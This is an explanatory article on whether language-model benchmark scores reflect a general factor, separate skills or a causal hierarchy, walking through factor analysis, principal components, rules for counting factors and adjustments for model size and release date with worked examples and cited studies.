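# Do the general capability factors of language models form a causal hierarchy?

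## What do general factor, specific skill and causal hierarchy mean?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and, in most cases, trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Developers and outside testers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark may test competition mathematics, another reading comprehension, and another programming. Scores on different benchmarks tend to be correlated across models, so a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in programming too.

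This pattern could have several causes. One underlying ability might drive performance on everything. Models might instead have many separate skills that overlap, or that the same training improves together. Or a few capabilities might form a causal order, so that improving instruction-following, for example, also improves mathematics. Which explanation is correct matters to anyone who trains models or forecasts what they will do. If one ability drives all scores, training that raises it should raise them all. Under a causal order, the benefit spreads only from earlier capabilities to later ones. If the scores share an outside cause, such as model size, training one skill may not improve the others.

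### From a score matrix to correlations

The starting point is a table of scores that Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls the score matrix. Each row is a model, each column is a benchmark, and each cell is the model's score on that benchmark. Together, the benchmarks form the benchmark battery. The score matrix below is invented, with scores in per cent.

| | Mathematics | Reading | Code |
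|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Model 4 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Model 5 | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Real score matrices are larger and have holes in them, often because nobody ran the oldest models on the newest benchmarks.

To find the correlation between mathematics and reading, we first subtract each column's average from its entries. Mathematics averages 50, which leaves −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. Reading averages 60, which leaves −20, 0, −10, 20 and 10. Multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding the products gives 800. The largest total that columns with this much spread could give is 1,000, so the correlation is 800/1,000, or 0.8. The same steps give 0.8 for mathematics and code, and 0.7 for reading and code. All three correlations are positive, a pattern that psychologists first found in human test scores and call a positive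 manifold.

A correlation of this kind measures differences between models, so it can't be computed for a single model, and adding 15 points to every model's reading score doesn't change it. It also depends on which models are in the rows. Without models 1 and 2, the correlation between mathematics and reading falls from 0.8 to 0.65.

### The factor model

Factor analysis accounts for a set of correlations by means of a smaller number of unobserved variables, the latent factors. Its equation, for one model, is

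x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of the model's scores, one per benchmark, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across all the models, and f is the list of the model's values on the latent factors. Λ (capital lambda) is a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor. Its entries are the loadings, the weights that link factors to benchmarks. The term e contains the part of each benchmark score that the factors don't explain. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the equation to language models, where e includes, for example, the effect of one benchmark's peculiar phrasing or required answer format.

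Some of the usual assumptions are harmless. For instance, giving every factor a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 only fixes the units. Shalizi (2016) points out in *Factor Models* that the assumptions that could be false are that the leftover terms don't correlate with the factors or with one another. If these assumptions hold, benchmarks correlate only because they load on the same factors.

With a single factor f, two benchmarks have the scores x₁ = λ₁f + e₁ and x₂ = λ₂f + e₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are their loadings and e₁ and e₂ are the leftovers. Because both scores have variance 1, their correlation is the average of x₁x₂ over the models. This product equals λ₁λ₂f² plus three terms that each contain a leftover. Those three terms average to zero by assumption, and f² averages 1, so the correlation is λ₁λ₂.

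Revelle (2025), in *Dimension reduction through factor analysis, principal components analysis and cluster analysis*, gives an example in which three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor. The first and second tests then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the first and third at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the second and third at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a test's loading is its communality, the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. The communalities of these tests are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. The rest of each test's variance is its uniqueness, which is 0.19, 0.36 and 0.51 respectively.

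In practice, researchers know the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. The square of the first loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation on the invented score matrix gives loadings of about 0.96 for mathematics and 0.84 for both reading and code.

That result shows little, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. Almost any three positive correlations will fit a single factor, unless a loading comes out above 1. Four benchmarks make a test possible, because they have six correlations but only four loadings. Revelle's example has a fourth variable with a loading of 0.6, which correlates with the first three at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. If one factor is enough, certain products of correlations must be equal, and here 0.72 × 0.42 and 0.54 × 0.56 both come to 0.3024. Products that differed by more than sampling error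 would rule out a single factor. Shalizi notes that other models imply the same equalities, so equal products do not prove that there is one.

Another difficulty with two or more factors is that different sets of factors can produce the same correlations. Suppose mathematics loads 0.8 on one factor and 0.4 on another, and reading loads 0.4 on the first and 0.8 on the second. Their correlation is the sum of the products, 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. An analyst could call these factors a mathematical skill and a verbal skill, each of some use for both benchmarks. If the analyst rotates the two axes by 45 degrees, both benchmarks load about 0.85 on the first new factor, while mathematics loads about 0.28 on the second and reading about −0.28. The correlation is still 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64, but the description is now a general factor plus a contrast between mathematics and reading.

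Statisticians call this the rotation problem. The loadings are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited scores of the same kind would not settle which set of loadings is the true one. Analysts choose a rotation by convention, often the one that gives each factor a few large loadings and many small ones. This makes the factors easier to name but is not evidence that they exist as separate parts of a model.

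### Principal components

Much of the work on benchmark scores uses principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis and often called by that name. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as benchmarks. The factor model instead treats each score as a sum of factors and a leftover.

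The procedure is pure algebra and works on any score matrix. It includes no hypothesis about how the scores arose, so no score matrix could count against it. According to Kearns, keeping the first few components amounts to using the factor model x = Λf + e with e set to zero. All variance then counts as shared, including variance specific to one benchmark.

Revelle applies factor analysis and principal component analysis to the same correlations among six variables, whose true loadings on a single factor are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Factor analysis recovers these loadings. The loadings on the first principal component are 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.50, which are too high for every variable but the first. They imply a correlation of 0.30 between the last two variables, when the true correlation is 0.20. The component also accounts for 53% of the total variance, while the factor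 accounts for 45%, so percentages of "variance explained" from the two methods are not comparable.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, prefer factor analysis for benchmark data because one idiosyncratic benchmark with a large variance can dominate a component. Their method, principal axis factoring, differs from component analysis only in how it treats the diagonal of the correlation table, where each benchmark's correlation with itself is 1. The analyst replaces each 1 with an estimate of that benchmark's communality and repeats the calculation until the estimates settle. When benchmarks have little unique variance, the two methods give nearly the same results.

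Unique variance can include real skill as well as noise, however. If only one benchmark in a battery tests chess, skill at chess ends up in the leftover term, along with any errors in the answer key. If the battery had a second chess benchmark, the same skill might show up as a factor, because what counts as shared depends on which other benchmarks are included.

### General factor and general ability

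A general factor is a latent factor on which every benchmark loads, though the term is used loosely, and Krakauer, for example, computes it as the first principal component. Both versions summarize how a group of models differ from one another. A general ability, by contrast, would be a single cause inside each model that raises its performance on every task. Krakauer takes this distinction from research on human intelligence, where the general factor is called *g*. That research separates psychometric *g*, a regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a capacity that is supposed to explain the regularity. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* calls *g* "reflective" if it causes test performance and "formative" if it results from that performance.

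A set of models can have a general factor without any general ability. Suppose each model has two wholly separate mechanisms, one for arithmetic and one for reading. Laboratories with more money train their models for longer, and longer training improves both mechanisms. Arithmetic and reading scores will then correlate across models, and with a few more such mechanisms, a single factor could fit every correlation. Yet damaging the arithmetic mechanism in any one of these models would not affect its reading. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* warns psychologists against the corresponding mistake of treating relations between different people's scores as a description of processes within one person.

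A specific skill is a capability that affects some tasks and leaves others unchanged, like the arithmetic mechanism in that example. Maimon and colleagues call each of their latent factors a "skill", but say they use the word only to describe how models behave.

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2022) calls a factor model "basic" if it describes only the scores and their correlations, and "structural" if it also assumes that nothing changes a score except through the factor. A good fit supports the basic model but doesn't establish the structural one. The paper shows how an experiment can help test the structural model.

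In the earlier example, the three benchmarks had loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If a training method raises scores on the first benchmark by 0.45 standard deviations, and it worked through the factor, it must have raised the factor by 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, so the other two benchmarks should gain 0.40 and 0.35. A gain on the first with no gain on the others would refute the structural model, even if one factor fitted the correlations well. It would not rule out a general ability, because a language model could have both a general ability and a specific skill in mathematics, and the training might have improved only the skill.

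### Three meanings of hierarchy

In intelligence research, a hierarchy is usually a statistical arrangement. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations* describes the standard version for human tests. Individual tests are at the bottom, group factors shared by related tests are above them, and a general factor is at the top because the group factors also correlate. A factor ranks higher if it covers more tests. An analyst can build this hierarchy from one table of correlations, without intervening on the people tested.

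Developmental researchers study a different order, the order in which a learner acquires abilities. *Binet's Error* treats this as a separate question from how many abilities there are, and one that the study of structure pushed aside. Learning one ability before another suggests that the first contributes to the second, but does not establish it. A language model might master spelling before multiplication only because its training text contains far more words than calculations, and it might have learned multiplication just as fast without learning to spell.

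The title question uses the remaining sense, which is causal. A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, with no path of arrows that leads back to its start. An arrow from A to B means that an intervention on A, a deliberate change to A alone, changes B. A causal hierarchy is a causal graph of capabilities in which earlier ones influence later ones and not the reverse. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) defines its arrows by interventions, so the order it reports for three capabilities is a causal claim.

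In their equations, each capability is a weighted sum of the capabilities with arrows into it, plus its own source of variation. In a chain from A to B to C with illustrative weights of 0.5 and 0.4, raising A by one unit raises B by 0.5 and C by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Raising B by one unit raises C by 0.4 and leaves A unchanged. If an experimenter raises A but holds B fixed, C does not change, because A affects C only through B. The correlation between A and B, by contrast, is the same whichever of the two comes first.

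A causal hierarchy can differ from the other kinds of hierarchy. The general factor at the top of a statistical hierarchy need not appear in the causal graph, and a capability that affects only two benchmarks could still come first in the causal order.

Variables can also correlate with no arrow between them if a confounder influences both. For language models, an obvious candidate is the base model, the pretrained model from which developers make many variants by post-training (all the training that follows pretraining). Suppose that four variants of a weak base model have mathematics and reading scores of (30, 30), (30, 50), (50, 30) and (50, 50), and that four variants of a stronger base model score 30 points higher on both. The correlation between mathematics and reading is zero within each group, but 0.69 when all eight variants are in one score matrix. Jin and colleagues therefore place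 the base model in their graph as a common cause of every capability, and treat fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) as an intervention on the capabilities.

In practice, it is hard to change one capability alone, as the definition of an arrow requires. Fine-tuning adjusts many of a network's weights at once, and a data set meant to teach instruction-following may well contain some arithmetic. If mathematics scores then rise, better instruction-following may have caused the gain, or the training may have improved mathematics directly. Only the first would be an arrow from instruction-following to mathematics.

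## How many dimensions do benchmark scores have?

Published counts of the factors behind benchmark scores range from one to eight. In nearly every set of benchmarks, though, the scores correlate positively and one component is much larger than the others. The counts differ mainly because analysts use different rules for deciding which smaller components to keep, and because they study different benchmarks and models.

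### How strongly scores correlate

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database. A rank correlation compares how two benchmarks order the models and ignores the size of the gaps, which helps when scores on an easy benchmark bunch up near 100%. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for two from different categories. Benchmarks on the same subject therefore agree only modestly more than benchmarks on different subjects, although some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

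*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests, with individual values from 0.35 to 0.99. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 0.56 for older models and more varied tasks. Tests of human ability typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

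Part of the gap between models and people may come from measurement error, which weakens correlations. Models' scores may contain less of it, because a benchmark can have thousands of questions and models don't get tired. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. They also concede that their tests cover a narrower range than a full battery for humans, which includes tasks such as spatial puzzles.

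### Eigenvalues and effective dimensionality

We use the eigenvalues of the correlation table to estimate how many dimensions the scores have. Each principal component has an eigenvalue, which is its variance when every benchmark is scaled to have a variance of 1. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so dividing an eigenvalue by that number gives the component's share of the total variance.

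Suppose five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.8. The first principal component weights them equally and has an eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The other four eigenvalues are 0.2 each, so the first component explains 4.2/5 = 84% of the variance. If the correlations are 0.5 instead, the first eigenvalue is 3, the other four are 0.5 each, and the first component explains 60%.

Effective dimensionality summarizes the eigenvalues in one number. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) calculates it by squaring the sum of the eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of their squares. It ranges from 1, when a single component holds all the variance, to the number of benchmarks, when none of them correlate. It is 25 / (4.2² + 4 × 0.2²) = 25/17.8, or about 1.4, for the first battery and 25 / (9 + 1) = 2.5 for the second.

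The same formula can be written as k / (1 + (k − 1)m), where k is the number of benchmarks and m is the average squared correlation between them. Effective dimensionality thus depends on how strong the correlations are, but not on which benchmarks correlate with each other. It also has a ceiling, which is 4 if every pair correlates at 0.5 (so m is 0.25), however many benchmarks we add.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, warn against reading effective dimensionality as a count of factors, because it includes noise. They calculated it for BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from whether each model passed or failed each of the 1,140 tasks. The result was 29, but only eight or nine components were larger than those in randomly shuffled data.

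### Rules for keeping factors

There are as many principal components as benchmarks, so an analyst needs a rule for how many to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component has more variance than a single benchmark. A variance threshold adds components, largest first, until their combined share of the variance reaches a fixed level, such as 85%.

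These rules can disagree even on very simple data. In the battery where every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.8, the Kaiser rule keeps one component, but an 85% threshold keeps two because the first explains only 84% of the variance. When the correlations are 0.5, the Kaiser rule keeps one and the threshold keeps four. A single factor reproduces all the correlations in both batteries, so the extra components contain only variance specific to individual benchmarks.

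The Kaiser rule has the opposite weakness when there are few models, because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis allows for this by comparing the real eigenvalues with those of random tables that have the same number of rows and columns as the score matrix. It counts factors in order, starting with the largest eigenvalue, and stops when a real eigenvalue fails to exceed the random one of the same rank. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which applies the method to the habits of AI agents, uses 500 random tables and requires each real eigenvalue to exceed 95% of its random counterparts. Ilić and Gignac cite an estimate that parallel analysis still gets the number of factors wrong about a quarter of the time.

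Some analysts instead plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, judge by eye where the curve flattens (the "elbow"), and keep the eigenvalues before that point. The Hull method selects the number of factors after which adding more improves the fit little.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) shows that one data set can support different numbers of dimensions. The first component explains almost 70% of the variance, which fits a single general factor. The elbow method allows two more components, and parallel analysis supports up to three in total. For predicting unseen scores, two dimensions worked best in some cases and more than three in others.

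### One, three or eight factors

According to Kearns, Burnell and colleagues were the first to extract factors from language model scores. They used 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, and 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection. The Hull method suggested three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variance. They named these comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next piece of a text).

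This is weak evidence that there are exactly three factors. The 27 tasks have 351 correlations, and 29 models are too few to estimate them well. The Tucker–Lewis index, which measures how well a factor model reproduces the correlations and should be at least 0.95 by convention, was only 0.61. The factors' correlations with instruction tuning, or training models to follow instructions, are better evidence that the factors are distinct. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), so these two factors can't be the same dimension.

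Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general factor above them, however. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and those two correlated at 0.22. We can calculate the three factors' loadings on a general factor by treating them as if they were benchmarks. The squared loading of comprehension is 0.51 × 0.43 / 0.22, or almost exactly 1, so the general factor would be nearly identical to comprehension. This calculation is rough because there are so few models, and the 95% interval for the 0.22 correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

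Ilić and Gignac analyzed far more models. They started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and had 591 left after removing near-copies. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor solution fitted poorly, with a fit index of 0.81. A two-factor solution reached only 0.87, and its factors correlated at 0.78.

The researchers settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower factor that is uncorrelated with it. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, and the narrower one linked tests of knowledge and reading. The fit index rose to 0.98, but only after the researchers let three pairs of very similar tests correlate for reasons outside the factors. So even where parallel analysis found one dimension, one factor did not describe the data adequately.

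Ilić and Gignac call their general factor "artificial general ability", a neutral term that leaves open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning learned expertise. In earlier work, Gignac and a colleague had defined artificial intelligence as the capacity to complete novel tasks, and had argued that the evidence for language models pointed more towards achievement. A model may answer a law question simply because its training text covered that law. Models that learned more would then do better on many tests at once, producing a general factor even without intelligence. Developers try to keep test questions out of the training data, which counts somewhat in favour of intelligence. Settling the question would require tasks known to be new to the models, because no analysis of the existing correlations can show how a model arrived at its answers.

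The general factor is even stronger in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

The highest count, eight, comes from Maimon and colleagues, who tested 60 models on 44 tasks. They chose this number using an 85% variance threshold and the Kaiser rule, which keeps components with eigenvalues above 1. Both criteria are lenient for a score matrix of this shape. With 44 tasks, an eigenvalue of 1 represents only 2.3% of the variance. A formula that Wang gives for unrelated benchmarks implies that pure noise in a 60 × 44 table would produce eigenvalues of up to about 3.4, and that the Kaiser rule would keep more than a dozen of the components.

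Even so, the eight factors are not necessarily noise. When Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models at random, every factor reappeared, rotated by less than 14 degrees. This is a mild test, because the remaining models were all in the original group and so share its chance patterns. They ran a harder test on a different leaderboard, for models that convert sentences into lists of numbers, where they extracted six factors and compared them across separate groups of models. The first three were stable, but the fifth and sixth rotated by more than 70 degrees. The weakest of the eight language-model factors, which concerns social and ethical judgment, also looks doubtful, because its highest loading is 0.38, or about 14% of one task's variance. Maimon and colleagues present eight as a workable level of detail and do not claim that it is the one correct number.

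| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then comparison of fit | A general factor and a narrower one |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% threshold | Eight factors |

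### The choice of benchmarks

The studies in the table used different rules, batteries and models, so a difference between two counts can't be put down to the rule alone. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between the counts of one and three partly to batteries that are not diverse enough to reveal the structure of capabilities.

Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. Three of these nine, which cover ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are nearly the same test. Sha and Zhao found similar overlap in a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, where two of the six benchmarks correlate at 0.96. The six benchmarks together have an effective dimensionality of 1.7, and the first component accounts for 76% of the variance.

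Wang calculated a higher effective dimensionality, 7.12, for a broader set of 31 benchmarks and 49 models, using data from Epoch AI. The benchmarks covered writing, image tasks and work by AI agents as well as mathematics, code and knowledge. The larger number of benchmarks alone can't explain this figure, because the formula would give only 1.8 if all 31 correlated at 0.73. A value of 7.12 requires a typical (root-mean-square) correlation of about 0.33, much lower than in most other studies. This may be partly because the 49 models are all near the frontier and so differ less in general ability than a wider sample would.

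Haznitrama and colleagues also tested ten recent models on puzzles outside the usual batteries. One was a set of visual patterns with a missing piece, adapted from a standard test of human reasoning. Scores on it correlated at just 0.09 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, though that figure is very uncertain with so few models. If the correlation held up in a larger sample, a battery with several such puzzles would have a second large factor that could not be detected with their ten-benchmark battery.

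### The range of models

Effective dimensionality also depends on how much the models differ in overall performance. If the five benchmarks in the earlier example correlate at 0.8 because they all depend on one general factor, that factor accounts for 0.8 of each benchmark's variance, and influences specific to that benchmark account for the other 0.2. In a subset of the models where the factor's standard deviation is half as large, its variance is a quarter as large. The factor then contributes 0.2 to each benchmark's variance, while the specific influences still contribute 0.2. The correlation falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5, and effective dimensionality rises from 1.4 to 2.5, even though there is still only one general factor and no model has changed.

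Wang found rises of this kind in real leaderboards. Effective dimensionality rose from 1.88 for all models to 2.86 for the top half on the six-benchmark Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 2.11 to 4.80 on a battery of 12 benchmarks. Wang thinks the smaller dimensions become visible once the gap between weak and strong models is gone. This interpretation calls for caution because, by the calculation above, benchmark-specific noise would become more visible too.

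In the 31-benchmark battery, effective dimensionality fell instead, from 7.12 to 5.71. The drop may reflect the number of models more than their capabilities. According to a formula in Sha and Zhao's paper, 31 unrelated benchmarks would have an effective dimensionality of about 19 with 49 models and about 14 with half as many, so results from small and large groups of models are hard to compare.

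The choice of models can even reverse the sign of a correlation. Sha and Zhao report that scores on a benchmark of competition mathematics and one of reasoning about stories correlate at 0.50 across 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a curated subset of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size, since larger models score higher on both benchmarks and mixing small and large models therefore pushes the correlation up. Epoch AI notes that release date has a similar effect. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models released so far apart in the same order.

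Another problem is that a leaderboard may list hundreds of near-copies of a few base models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that this makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the factors towards the largest model families. But Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, so removing more of the near-copies made little difference in their study.

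### One large dimension and several small ones

Smaller components can matter even when one component dominates. For example, three mathematics benchmarks and three reading benchmarks might correlate at 0.8 within each group and at 0.6 between the groups. The first eigenvalue is then 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 4.4, which is 73% of the variance. The second component, which contrasts mathematics with reading, has an eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 = 0.8, or 13% of the variance. The other four eigenvalues are 0.2 each.

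The Kaiser rule discards the second component because its eigenvalue, 0.8, is less than 1. Parallel analysis also discards it if it uses principal components. But some analysts first replace the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation table with communalities, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* does this too. Here each communality is 0.8, which lowers the second eigenvalue to 0.6. The eigenvalues of a large random table treated the same way are close to zero, so parallel analysis now keeps the second factor. Two studies can therefore both report using parallel analysis but find different numbers of factors.

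The discarded component would be useful to anyone choosing a model for mathematics, even though it accounts for only 13% of the total variance. It captures how strong a model is at mathematics relative to reading. Across models, the difference between the average mathematics score and the average reading score has a variance of 0.53. Three quarters of this variance (0.40) is systematic, meaning that it comes from what the benchmarks in each group share. The other 0.13 is specific to single benchmarks.

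Hardy and colleagues tested whether real data have this mixed structure. They compared six arrangements of factors, using the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from the six-benchmark leaderboard. They scored each arrangement on held-out answers by the probability that it gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability was 0.90 for a general factor alone and 0.95 for a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Letting the separate factors correlate improved the fit to the original correlations slightly, but the probability on held-out answers fell to 0.77 because the model had begun to fit noise.

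Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives an example of a smaller dimension. The first component of its benchmark data explains about half the variance and has positive weights on every benchmark. The second is only borderline significant by parallel analysis. It has positive weights on tests of AI agents, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that this reflects Anthropic's focus on agents that write code. If so, the second component is partly a result of one company's training choices, and it could shrink or disappear if other companies made the same choices.

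## How much of the general factor is scale, release date or shared ancestry?

Some models on a leaderboard have a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as others, some came out years earlier, and hundreds may descend from the same base model. Any of these differences can make benchmark scores correlate, even if no ability links the benchmarks. When researchers adjust for size or release date, the general factor usually shrinks but does not disappear. How to interpret this result depends on how size and date affect scores.

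### How a mixed population produces correlation

Suppose a tenfold increase in parameters adds 10 points to a model's mathematics score and 10 points to its reading score, through separate mechanisms. The other influences on the two scores are unrelated, and they give each score a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 100. If model sizes have a standard deviation of one power of ten, size adds another 100 to the variance of each score. The two scores share only the variance due to size, so their correlation is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5.

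If model size is the only link between two benchmarks, it acts as a single factor, and the correlation between the benchmarks is the product of their correlations with size. The same holds for release date, with score changes measured in points per year instead of points per tenfold increase in size.

The usual remedy is to predict each score from size, subtract the prediction, and correlate what is left. In this example the adjusted correlation is zero, which is correct because the two mechanisms share only size.

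### Why adjusting for scale can remove real ability

Now suppose instead that size raises a single general ability, which adds the same 10 points to both scores. The score matrix would be the same, and the adjusted correlation would again be zero. But the general ability would have produced the whole correlation, and adjusting for size would have removed its effect.

The ability may also vary for reasons unrelated to size, such as better training text. If those reasons add a further 50 to the variance of both scores, the raw correlation is 150/250 = 0.6 and the correlation adjusted for size is 50/150 = 0.33. The adjusted figure understates the ability's share of the variance in each score, which is 60%. A correlation that remains after the adjustment is evidence that the benchmarks share something besides size, but the absence of one is not evidence against a general ability.

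Adjusting only for parameter count can also remove too little of the effect of scale, because developers can train models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Training compute depends on both, and a common estimate of it is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The effect of extra text stays in the adjusted scores, where it can still make benchmarks correlate.

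### Parameter count

Kearns adjusted for parameter count in a sample of 4,395 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. He used 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which language models once did worse than the average human rater. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from the logarithm of parameter count. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. He then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance.

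These figures are consistent with each other. If size explained about 31% of the variance in every subtask, controlling for size would lower a correlation of 0.64 to 0.48. Size would have to explain 64% of a typical subtask's variance to account for the whole correlation, which is more than it explained for any of the 19 subtasks.

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion from a second analysis, in which he fitted models with five factors each. In an ordinary factor model of the raw scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. His "structured capabilities model" adds parameter count as an influence on every factor, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size and that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac is probably one too.

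However, the structured model also differs from the ordinary one by applying a logit transform to the scores. A third version, with the transform but without parameter count, gave almost the same split.

| Scores | Parameter count in the model | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Adding model size to the analysis of the transformed scores therefore changed almost nothing, and the transform alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. The transform takes the logarithm of (score − chance) / (1 − score), where chance is the accuracy of random guessing. On two-option questions, a rise from 55% to 60% adds 0.81 to the transformed score, while a rise from 75% to 80% adds only 0.41, so the transform gives more weight to differences between models that barely beat chance. This may bring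 out real differences between tasks, but it also magnifies noise in scores close to chance.

Parameter count also explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three new factors, so their correlations with size are about 0.62, 0.74 and 0.64. If size were the only link between the factors, they would correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. An analyst could then extract a general factor from them, as they could from the three correlated factors of Burnell and colleagues.

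The fit statistics don't settle the matter either. Of the two models of transformed scores, the one without size reproduced the correlations slightly better, with a comparative fit index of 0.984 against 0.978, but the one with size did better on two criteria that weigh a model's likelihood against its number of parameters. We would expect the model with size to do better on those criteria if size helps to predict scores, but that doesn't mean the general factor isn't real. Kearns says that his model is purely observational and supports no causal claims.

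His prediction experiment is evidence that the subtasks share more than parameter count. He left out one subtask at a time and predicted its scores either from size alone or from factors estimated from the other 18 subtasks. He fitted each prediction rule to the lowest 80% of scores and tested it on the highest 20%. Size alone did worse on all 19 subtasks, with an average squared error of 3.56 on the transformed scale, compared with 1.16 for the factors. If the subtasks had only parameter count in common, the factors should have predicted scores little better than size did. Their advantage could still come from differences in training text or fine-tuning quality rather than from a general ability.

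A fuller measure of scale doesn't account for everything either. Jin and colleagues predicted the scores of officially released models from their pretraining compute and whether they had been fine-tuned. These two variables explained 60% of the variance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 57% on BIG-Bench Hard, but only 36% on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and 18% on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. They could therefore produce a correlation of at most 0.59 between MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (the square root of 0.60 × 0.57) and at most 0.25 between IFEval and MuSR.

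Size can matter even less in a more varied group of models. Maimon and colleagues found a noticeable correlation with size (0.72) for only one of their eight factors, the one for truthfulness and instruction-following, and that correlation was mainly due to one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They attribute high scores on the other factors to a match between the skill and a model's training data and architecture. This is weaker evidence than the leaderboard results because it covers only 60 models, few of them very large, but it counts against treating every shared dimension as size.

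### Release date

Krakauer adjusted for release date instead. His score matrix covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 have scores on all five of his core benchmarks. These are MMLU, GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions).

He fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept each model's distance from the line. Release date alone explained between 47% of the variance in scores (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond). After he removed the trend, the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71. A similar adjustment in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%.

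The drop can be small even though release date explains about half or more of each score, because removing the trend reduces the variance of each benchmark as well as the covariance of each pair. The correlation stays high if models that are ahead of their time in mathematics are also ahead in programming. Such models might simply be larger than others of the same age, but Krakauer has parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models, too few to adjust for both release date and size.

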